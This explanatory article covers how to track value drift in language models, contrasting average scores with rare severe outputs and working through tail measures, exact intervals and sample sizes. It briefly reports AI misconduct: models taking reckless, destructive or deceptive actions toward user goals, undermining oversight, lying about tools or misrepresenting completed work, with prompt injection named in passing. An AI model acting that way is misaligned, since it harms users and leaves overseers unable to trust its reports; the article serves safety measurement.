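# Average Scores and Rare Severe Outputs in Tracking the Value Drift of AI Models

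## What do average scores and tail measures record?

Value drift is a change between versions of an AI language model in what it tends to do when values are at stake. A later version might refuse fewer dangerous requests, or agree more readily with a user's mistaken belief. Companies update their models often, and an update can shift these tendencies even when the developers meant to change something else. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless.

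Providers may change a model without telling users. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, where a provider keeps the same model but changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind an unchanged name. The effect can be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two sets of ChatGPT-5 tests run through the same programming interface about two months apart. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by roughly ten to one, but by October positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by a similar factor. The August figures came from another benchmark's original run, so some of the gap could reflect differences in set-up. That explanation is less likely because the same comparison for the older ChatGPT-4o gave roughly equal results on both dates.

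### How researchers track drift

Researchers usually fix a set of prompts, run each version of the model on them, have a judge rate the outputs, and compare the ratings. The judge can be a person or a classifier, but it is now most often another language model.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, applied this procedure to successive checkpoints of a model in training. They sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the five answers to each question, then over the 50 questions on each topic, and measured drift as the difference between the averages at two checkpoints. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations, its average probability of a neutral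 stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on a synthetic set of task instructions changed that probability by only 0.01 and raised the probability of support by 0.15.

Kaplan measures drift using labels instead of stances. Each test covers one tendency, such as whether the model declines resources it does not need, and has 30 questions, each worded six ways. A classifier labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the difference in the share of aligned replies between two versions of the model.

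Both designs yield a mean score, the average rating of a model's outputs over a test set. A share of aligned replies is also a mean score, with 0 and 1 as the only possible ratings. A mean score is a good guide to whether the typical output has moved, but it carries no information about how the ratings spread around the average. Bhatia and colleagues' procedure reduces 2,750 answers to a few numbers per topic, and a reader can't tell from those numbers whether the five answers to a question agreed or one of them was extreme. The spread can be wide. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-5 had a mean score of only 0.28 for the intensity of escalating behaviour, but a standard deviation across conversations of 0.44, which the paper describes as a long tail. A few severe outputs barely move an average over thousands, so tracking them requires a separate measure.

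### Measures of the tail

A severe event is an output or action that exceeds a harm threshold evaluators set in advance. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations on Claude.ai from none to severe for their potential to distort a user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe.

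The event rate is the share of outputs, over a stated distribution of prompts, that are severe events. It is also an average, but unlike a mean score, it counts every output below the severity threshold as zero, so slight improvements in other answers cannot offset a severe event.

Behind the event rate stands a finer quantity, the per-prompt risk: the probability that one output sampled for a given prompt is a severe event. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and harmful instructions the hundredth time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk. The average of the per-prompt risks over the distribution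 of prompts is the event rate. Several other measures start from the same list of risks:

- Worst-prompt risk is the largest per-prompt risk among a stated number of prompts.
- A tail quantile is the level of risk that only a stated share of prompts reach. If one prompt in 100 has a risk of 2% or more, then 2% is the quantile for the top 1%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one severe event over a stated number of uses. If the uses have risks p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ): the chance that every use passes without an event, subtracted from one.

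Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, is the average of the worst stated share of outcomes. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) reports it for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response for harm, and the researchers averaged the scores over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46), but its average over the worst 5% was 8% higher (3.78 against 3.50). None of the model-by-model results support the paper's headline claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. The scores are ratings of harm, and Abhishek and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities.

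### Two sources of rarity

A severe output can be rare because the prompt that provokes it is rare, or because the model almost never produces it even when the prompt is common. Angell and colleagues describe the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs as two axes of safety evaluation, and observe that most existing tests vary the inputs but sample only one or a few outputs for each.

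A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Two models receive the same 1,000 prompts, which users send equally often. The "concentrated" model produces a severe event half the time on one prompt and never on the other 999. The "diffuse" model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing one on each prompt.

| Measure | Concentrated model | Diffuse model |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
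| Worst-prompt risk among the 1,000 prompts | 50% | 0.05% |
| Tail quantile, top 1% of prompts | 0% | 0.05% |
| Average per-prompt risk over the worst 5% of prompts | 1% | 0.05% |
| Aggregate risk when users send each prompt once | 50% | 39% |

The event rates are equal, while the worst-prompt risks differ by a factor of 1,000. The tail quantile even ranks the models the other way round, because the top 1% contains ten prompts and only one of them is dangerous for the concentrated model. (If the 1,000 uses are random draws from the prompts, so that some prompts recur and others never come up, the aggregate risk is 39% for both.)

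Evaluators could hardly tell these models apart with one output per prompt, because they would most likely see one event or none from either. With 20 outputs per prompt, they would expect ten events from each model. The concentrated model's events would all fall on one prompt, while the diffuse model's would be spread over about ten. The remedies also differ, because a developer can filter or retrain against a single bad prompt, but the diffuse model has no particular prompt to fix.

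Real models show the diffuse pattern. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests in plain wording, without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training). For each request, they first took one output, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then 10,000 outputs with ordinary random sampling. They counted an output as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

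These percentages measure how many requests produced at least one harmful output, not how often harmful outputs occurred. A request with one harmful output in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000. The percentages are also sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if every output were harmless. Even so, a single output per prompt is a poor basis for calling a prompt safe. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in aggregate risk, which could be high in their experiments even when no single prompt was likely to elicit the harmful output.

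### What a rate depends on

The statement "the model produces severe outputs 0.1% of the time" is meaningful only if it specifies what counts as severe, the distribution of prompts and the test conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attack success rates, the share of attempts to break a model's safeguards that succeed. Such a rate estimates an underlying probability, which is likewise defined only for a given criterion of success, and for given prompts and conditions. The paper likens comparing two rates that differ in these respects to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Collecting more data does not make such rates comparable, even when they come from two versions of one model.

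The overall rate of severe outputs can depend more on the prompt distribution than on the model. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, their term for distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development. If relationship conversations make up 5% of traffic and have a rate of 8%, and everything else has a rate of 1%, the overall rate is 1.35%. If their share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 1.7%, even though the model hasn't changed.

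A rate measured on deliberately difficult prompts is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues contrast a uniform sample of ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. They report event rates from the uniform sample per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The rate also depends on the unit. Sharma and colleagues count per conversation, and a long conversation contains many turns in which something can go wrong.

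Results also depend on the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the classification changed at least once on 18 to 28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, repeated runs received different classifications on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of that variation comes from the judge. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, perhaps because the outputs were less coherent.

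Whether a model reasons before it answers can affect measured drift far more than temperature does. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning on, which is the default, the two differed by 1.2 percentage points on the self-interest test, which is within the noise. An evaluator who tested only this setting would have reported no drift. With reasoning off, the same two models differed by 30.4 points.

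The harm threshold is the easiest of these choices to overlook. In Larsen's detailed run on Llama 3.1 8B, the model fully complied in 5.9% of responses and partly complied in another 10.9%. The harmful-output rate is therefore 5.9% if only full compliance counts, but 16.8% if partial compliance counts too. A tracker who counts partial compliance for one version of a model but not for the next will record a drop even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

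### Why scale matters

Rare events matter because people use these models so much. If each use carries a one-in-a-million risk, a million uses produce one severe event on average. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and it rises to 95% after three million uses. This probability is easy to confuse with the average number of events, and Angell and colleagues round it up to 1 in their illustration of the million-use case.

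Sharma and colleagues used a classifier on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 and found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative assumption, would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. An event a thousand times rarer would still occur about 76 times a day.

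Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose an update triples the chance that an output is severe, from one in a million to three in a million. Over a million outputs, the chance of at least one severe output rises from 63% to 95%. A test of 1,000 outputs would contain no severe ones 99.9% of the time before the update and 99.7% of the time after it.

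## Why can the average stay flat while severe outputs become more common?

A short calculation shows how far severe outputs can multiply before the average moves noticeably.

Let r be the event rate, A the average score of ordinary outputs and S the average score of severe ones. The mean score is then

M = (1 − r)A + rS = A − r(A − S).

Suppose an update raises the event rate from r₁ to r₂ and leaves A and S as they were. The mean changes by

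M₂ − M₁ = −(r₂ − r₁)(A − S),

which is the change in the event rate times the gap in score between ordinary and severe outputs. The minus sign is there because the mean falls when the rate rises.

Suppose a model's ordinary answers average 95 out of 100, its severe answers score 0, and an update raises the rate of severe answers from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The rate rises by 0.00009 and each severe answer scores 95 points below the ordinary average, so the mean falls by 0.0086 points, from 94.99905 to 94.9905. A table with one decimal place would show 95.0 both times. At 10 million conversations a day, the update would increase severe answers from 100 a day to 1,000.

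Chance variation in a test would hide a drop of this size. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 1,000 outputs has a standard error (its typical error from chance alone) of about 0.32 points, 37 times the drop. The event rate would have to rise by more than one percentage point to lower the mean by one point.

### Gains in ordinary answers

So far the calculation holds ordinary answers fixed, but developers usually update a model in order to improve them. If their average rises from A₁ to A₂, the change in the mean becomes

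M₂ − M₁ = (1 − r₂)(A₂ − A₁) − (r₂ − r₁)(A₁ − S).

An improvement of 0.0086 points in ordinary answers offsets the effect of the tenfold rise in severe answers on the mean. If ordinary answers improve by half a point, the rate of severe answers can rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 190, a 500-fold increase, before the mean drops below its starting value.

Real updates have improved some behaviours while worsening others. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures but was somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, where a model acts through software tools. One weakness was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice.

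Opposite changes can also occur within a single measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to flag harmful replies. For the two larger models, with about 8 billion parameters each, the overall share of harmful replies was close to what it had been before fine-tuning.

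After training on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B produced a much smaller share of harmful outputs than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a larger share on BeaverTails-Intent. An evaluator who used only one of these benchmarks would conclude that the maths training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they used. This is the clearest reversal in the study, but it concerns one model and one dataset, so it may not be typical.

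The benchmarks contain different kinds of questions. SORRY-Bench has 440 questions across 44 categories of risk, while BeaverTails-Intent has 500 questions that GPT-4o classified as harmful in purpose. A pooled score weights each benchmark by its number of questions, which need not match how often users make such requests.

Changing the judge's criterion could also reverse the direction of the measured change. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, the share of its replies that were harmful fell between the first and last pass through the data, but the share that complied with the unsafe request rose. In other cases the recorded change had little to do with values. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. The version that scored best on the science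 questions had a recorded harmful share of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model.

### Dilution across tests

A summary score usually averages over many tests as well as many outputs. If it gives equal weight to k tests, a change in one test's score moves the summary by only 1/k of that change. A fall of 10 points on one test out of 20 lowers the summary by half a point, which an evaluator could easily attribute to noise. If severe events occur in only one of the 20 tests, the drop of 0.0086 points in the earlier example shrinks to 0.0004. Kaplan, for instance, found drift that an overall score missed.

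Adding up event rates instead of averaging scores has a similar problem, because common failures dominate the total. OpenAI tracks 19 categories of undesirable behaviour, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that their rates span four orders of magnitude. If one category occurs in 1% of replies and another in 0.001%, a tenfold rise in the rarer one increases the total only from 1.001% to 1.01%.

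### Scales with a floor

On a scale from 0 to 100, no output can score below 0, however harmful it is. A reply that insults the user might score 20, and working instructions for a weapon can score at most 20 points lower. If severe outputs already score 0 and become more harmful but no more frequent in a later version, the mean score and the event rate don't change.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows how much a coarse scale can hide. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, and took three outputs per prompt in a short test and up to 100 in a long one. GPT-4o-mini labelled each output. Safe and coherent replies scored 1, and replies that hedged or partly helped without clearly refusing scored 0.5. Harmful replies and gibberish both scored 0.

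In the long test at temperature 0, 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs were harmful and 6.1% were gibberish. Suppose an update turned all the gibberish into harmful instructions. The mean score would not change, but the harmful share would rise from 1.3% to 7.4%.

Broadwater's main comparison is between two models that scored nearly the same on the short test, Gemma-3N-E4B (0.978) and GPT-OSS-20B (0.989). In the long test, 19.5% of Gemma's outputs and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's failed, meaning the judge did not label them safe and coherent. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid the difference.

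However, the number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation. Taking more outputs per prompt makes an average more precise but does not push it up or down. The labels from the long test imply mean scores of about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. These are well below the short-test scores, and chance would not readily explain the gap, so something else probably differed between the tests.

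The long test alone still supports the narrower conclusion that an average can compress differences in harm. Gemma's mean score was about 0.05 lower than GPT-OSS's, but its rate of harmful outputs was more than four times as high, at 5.4% against 1.3%. The ratio falls to 2.5 if every failure counts and rises to 11.4 if only pure gibberish is excluded. None of these rates is low enough to count as rare, so the study doesn't show how an average behaves when severe outputs are one in a million.

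Abhishek and colleagues met the same problem at the harmful end of their scale. Their judges rated each response from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, meaning how sound its claims were. The researchers combined the four ratings into one harm score:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

The average H over each model's worst 5% of prompts was between 0.962 and 0.998 for ten of the 11 models, so it barely separated them. The researchers therefore switched to a logarithmic score, L = −log(1 − H), which spreads out the top of the range. An increase in H from 0.99 to 0.999 is only 0.009, but it raises L by 2.3. The same ten models range from 3.5 to 8.4 on L.

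### Better scores and graver failures

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, scored better than its predecessors on summary measures of alignment but could do more harm when it failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". Anthropic also warns that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning", given its capability and skill in cybersecurity. The company considers the overall risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for previous models.

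According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two model generations earlier. Severe actions therefore did not become more common in this case. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic calls the final version "greatly improved" but does not claim that reckless and deceptive behaviour has disappeared.

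The rate fell while the harm that one action could do rose. The model also had more opportunities to act. Anthropic states in its risk report on Mythos Preview that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one.

Expected harm is the number of uses times the event rate times the average harm per event. If the event rate falls from 25% to 0.8%, a factor of about 31, expected harm stays the same if the product of the other two factors grows about 31-fold. No public figure shows whether it did. A score with a floor would reflect the lower event rate but not any increase in the number of uses or the average harm per event.

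Later models with good alignment scores have also taken such actions. In its June 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the model slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, roughly level with Opus 4.8, and ahead of all its other predecessors. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

### Severity weights and tail averages

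One possible fix is to score severe outputs so far below the ordinary scale that a single one outweighs thousands of good answers. If a severe output scores −100,000 in the running example, the tenfold rise in the event rate lowers the expected mean by 9 points instead of 0.0086.

A large penalty for each severe output makes the mean noisy. A test of 10,000 outputs would contain an average of 0.1 severe events before the update and one after it, and each event would lower the test's mean by 10 points. After the update, 37% of tests would contain no severe events and would show no decline. Before the update, about 10% would contain at least one and would show a large drop, even though the model had not changed.

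Giving severe outputs a heavier weight in the average helps only up to a point. If the rate of severe outputs rises from r₁ to r₂, and G is the gap in score between ordinary and severe outputs, the expected drop in the mean is G(r₂ − r₁). In a test of n outputs with severe rate r, the standard error due to severe outputs is G√(r(1 − r)/n). A heavier weight increases G, but both quantities are proportional to G, so their ratio stays the same. Weighting keeps variation in ordinary outputs from hiding the severe ones, but once the weight is large, the weighted mean carries almost the same information as a count of severe outputs.

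Someone also has to choose the weights. Abhishek and colleagues say that theirs express the risk preferences of whoever uses the measure. Their bias rating, for example, gives 65% of the weight to the intensity of the bias and 35% to the number of groups it affects. They present this as a judgment about which harms matter more, and accept that others may weight them differently.

Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst outcomes up to a chosen cut-off, such as the worst 5%. Each output in the worst 5% counts 20 times as much in this average as it does in the mean, so the tenfold rise in the running example would move it by up to about 0.17 points. This change is still very small because, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, severe outputs make up only 0.2% of the worst 5%. A cut-off at the worst 0.01% would isolate them, but in a test of 10,000 outputs the average would then depend on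 a single output.

To estimate how noisy their tail averages were, Abhishek and colleagues redrew their 901 prompts at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every score. For Llama 3.1 405B, which had the worst scores, the 95% interval extends about 7% either side of the mean and about 20% either side of the average over the worst 5% of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures are 14% for the mean and 13% for the tail average, so the tail average is not always noisier. The intervals don't include variation between responses to the same prompt, because the researchers took only one response per prompt.

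A single prompt can also strongly affect a tail average taken over about 45 prompts. The study's formula includes a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so a response scores at least 13.8 if all three judges give it the maximum harm rating on one dimension. Replacing a prompt that scores 3.5 with one that scores 13.8 would raise the tail average by 0.23. The tail averages of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the study's best example of similar means with different tails, differ by 0.28.

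The tail average could distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models. In the paper's own results, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and the tail average, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order flips between the two measures. Their tail averages differ by 0.45, with an interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the true difference could be zero.

### The case for averages

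Average scores are easy to measure, and they may track a general factor that also governs rare failures. If a model that is more careful in everyday answers is also less likely to produce severe outputs, its average score can stand in for the rate of severe outputs, which few evaluators have the resources to measure.

The results of Abhishek and colleagues fit this view better than the paper's argument suggests. Ranking the 11 models by mean or by tail average gives the same order for 54 of the 55 pairs. The means differ 14-fold between the best and worst models, while the tail averages differ only fivefold. The logarithmic score exaggerates high ratings, so its mean partly measures the tail, but ranking the models by the mean of the bounded score H still gives the same order as the tail average for 53 pairs.

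Sheahan and Carroll, of OpenAI, found similar agreement between two very different tests. Their prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, released with participants' consent. They had 15 models from four companies write a new final reply to 10,000 of these conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of what to look for. The conversations were mostly ordinary and short. About two thirds of the larger sample they drew from WildChat had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

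Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations designed to draw out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other high-stakes misconduct. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and the two tests ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models from their release dates.

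Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement and are unsure which is right. WildChat may pick up a broad safety tendency that extends to high-stakes behaviour, in which case an inexpensive average over ordinary conversations does provide information about severe failures. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score largely reflects common faults, such as complying too readily, refusing the wrong requests or making things up. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would provide little information about rare severe failures.

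Whichever is correct, the WildChat ranking contains almost no direct evidence about very rare events, since 10,000 replies would usually include none. The ranking can predict such events only if their rates rise and fall with the rates of the common faults that make up nearly all of what the judge flagged.

It is also easier for two tests to agree across companies and generations of models than to track drift. If newer models tend to be better on most measures, two tests can rank a mixed group almost identically even when neither would detect a small change between consecutive versions. In Abhishek and colleagues' results, the pairs of models that the tail average could not separate were mostly close in the ranking, and successive versions of one model are likely to be close too. Angell and colleagues also found that some rankings changed when they took more samples.

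The judge is also an OpenAI model and may favour replies from other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with a different judge, o3, and the order of the 15 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.971). But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri, which comes from a competitor of OpenAI, is better evidence that favouritism did not produce the ranking.

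Rankings for specific failures were much less consistent. For each of 18 categories of failure, Sheahan and Carroll compared how five OpenAI models ranked on WildChat with how they ranked in real ChatGPT traffic. The rank correlation averaged 0.57. In the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the rates estimated from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

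## How many samples does it take to see a rare rate change?

An evaluator who counts severe outputs instead of averaging scores will often find none. If a test of 1,000 outputs contains no severe ones, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would produce no severe outputs in 37% of such tests. The result limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

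### When the count is zero

Suppose each output is severe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n outputs contain no severe ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A model with a severe-output rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of producing no severe outputs in n samples. If a test of n samples finds none, 3/n is therefore an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

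The rule is familiar in medicine, where a drug trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that drug regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded cases doesn't prove that the drug is harmless. Readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

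If a language model produces 1,000 outputs and none are severe, the true rate of severe outputs could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate could mean 30,000 severe outputs daily. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 outputs with no severe ones among them.

The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed for a good chance of seeing an event at all. If the true rate is 3/n, a sample of n outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one event. Sheahan and Carroll use this to get a rate of about 0.003% for a sample of 100,000.

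### When the count is small

When a test finds one or more events, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper limit is the event rate that would produce that many events or fewer in only 2.5% of tests, and its lower limit is the rate that would produce that many or more in only 2.5% of tests. Statisticians call the interval exact because it includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

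The table shows the interval for a test of 10,000 outputs next to the normal interval most evaluators use, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Severe outputs in 10,000 | Exact 95% interval, per 10,000 | Normal 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
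| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 11.2 to 28.8 |

(The upper limit for zero events is 3.7 and not 3 because the exact interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

The normal interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, fails at low counts. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, so a test with no events produces an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. With one to three events, the lower limit is negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) documents both faults.

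In simulations of tests with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But the simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so most were far from rare. When a test contains one severe output on average, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests contain no severe outputs.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal interval adequate for tests with thousands of examples. That holds for common outcomes, but for rare ones the number of events matters more than the number of outputs. A test of 10,000 outputs with two severe ones is a small sample for estimating the rate of severe outputs.

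Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, another standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For severe events, the extra width is worth accepting. When a test contains 0.17 events on average, a 95% Wilson interval includes the true rate only about 84% of the time, because even one event puts the whole interval above the true rate.

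### Comparing two versions

Tracking drift means comparing two rates, each with its own uncertainty. Much recent work on this problem builds on or criticizes *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A score is then an estimate with a standard error, and an evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions a test needs.

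Suppose the old version has event rate p₀ and the new version has rate p₁, and an evaluator takes n independent outputs from each. For small rates, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about √((p₀ + p₁)/n). To find a change with 80% probability, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 makes it likely enough that the observed difference will clear the threshold. Solving for n gives

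n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where the squared term is about 7.85. Miller's more general formula reduces to this one when rates are small and the two versions are tested on unrelated prompts.

| Change in the event rate | Old rate 1 in 1,000 | Old rate 1 in 10,000 | Old rate 1 in 100,000 | Expected events, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half | 78,500 | 785,000 | 7.8 million | 78 and 118 |
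| Doubles | 23,500 | 235,000 | 2.4 million | 24 and 47 |
| Triples | 7,850 | 78,500 | 785,000 | 8 and 24 |
| Rises tenfold | 1,070 | 10,700 | 107,000 | 1 and 11 |

The middle columns give the number of outputs needed from each version. Kaplan says it takes about 4,000 independent replies per model to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, which is close to the 4,080 that the formula gives.

The last column doesn't depend on the old rate. To detect a doubling, an evaluator needs enough outputs to expect about 24 severe ones from the old version, whether that takes 24,000 outputs or 24 million. Each tenfold drop in the old rate therefore requires ten times as many outputs.

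If the old rate is close to zero, n is about 8/p₁. An evaluator who draws enough samples to expect three events from the new version will probably see at least one, but needs enough to expect about eight to reliably distinguish it from an old version that produces almost none.

Most tests use far fewer samples than this. Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point difference in average scores. With 1,000 outputs per version, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to rise roughly tenfold to be detected, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have to rise to about 0.8%. Kaplan's 35-question harmful-request test could detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

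At 80% power, the test misses one real change in five. Kaplan notes that anyone who considers a miss the more serious error should choose a higher power. Detecting the same change takes 34% more samples at 90% power and 66% more at 95%. Mistakes by the judge also increase the number of samples needed, as does repeating the test after every update.

### The fall in the mean, revisited

The same calculation shows how much is lost by averaging scores. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise from 1 in 100,000 lowered the mean score by 0.0086 points out of 100. To detect a difference d between two means, when individual scores have standard deviation s, an evaluator needs

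n = 7.85 × 2s²/d²

outputs per version. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 48 million outputs. Counting the severe outputs takes 107,000, about 450 times fewer. Even with the standard deviation of 10 points used earlier, the mean requires 21 million.

The gap comes from the ordinary variation of harmless answers, which affects the mean but not the count.

### When the counts are too small for the formula

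The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when either version is likely to produce only a few events. A common rule of thumb is to switch to an exact test when either version's expected count is below five. The tenfold rise in the table meets this condition, because the old version is expected to produce only one event.

Fisher's exact test is the standard choice, and for rare events it has a simple form. If an evaluator takes equally many outputs from each version and the rate hasn't changed, each severe output is equally likely to have come from either version. Suppose the new version produces five severe outputs and the old one none. If the rate hadn't changed, all five would come from the same version with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. With six severe outputs against none, the probability falls to 3.1%, which is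 significant.

| Severe outputs from the old version | Smallest significant count from the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

Weaker evidence would be significant under a test based on the normal approximation. With four events in one sample and none in the other, the difference is 2 standard errors, just past the threshold of 1.96, yet an unchanged model would split four events this unevenly one time in eight.

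With 107,000 outputs per version, an exact test would detect the tenfold rise about 79% of the time, close to the intended 80%. The evaluator can therefore use the formula for planning, as long as the final analysis uses the exact test.

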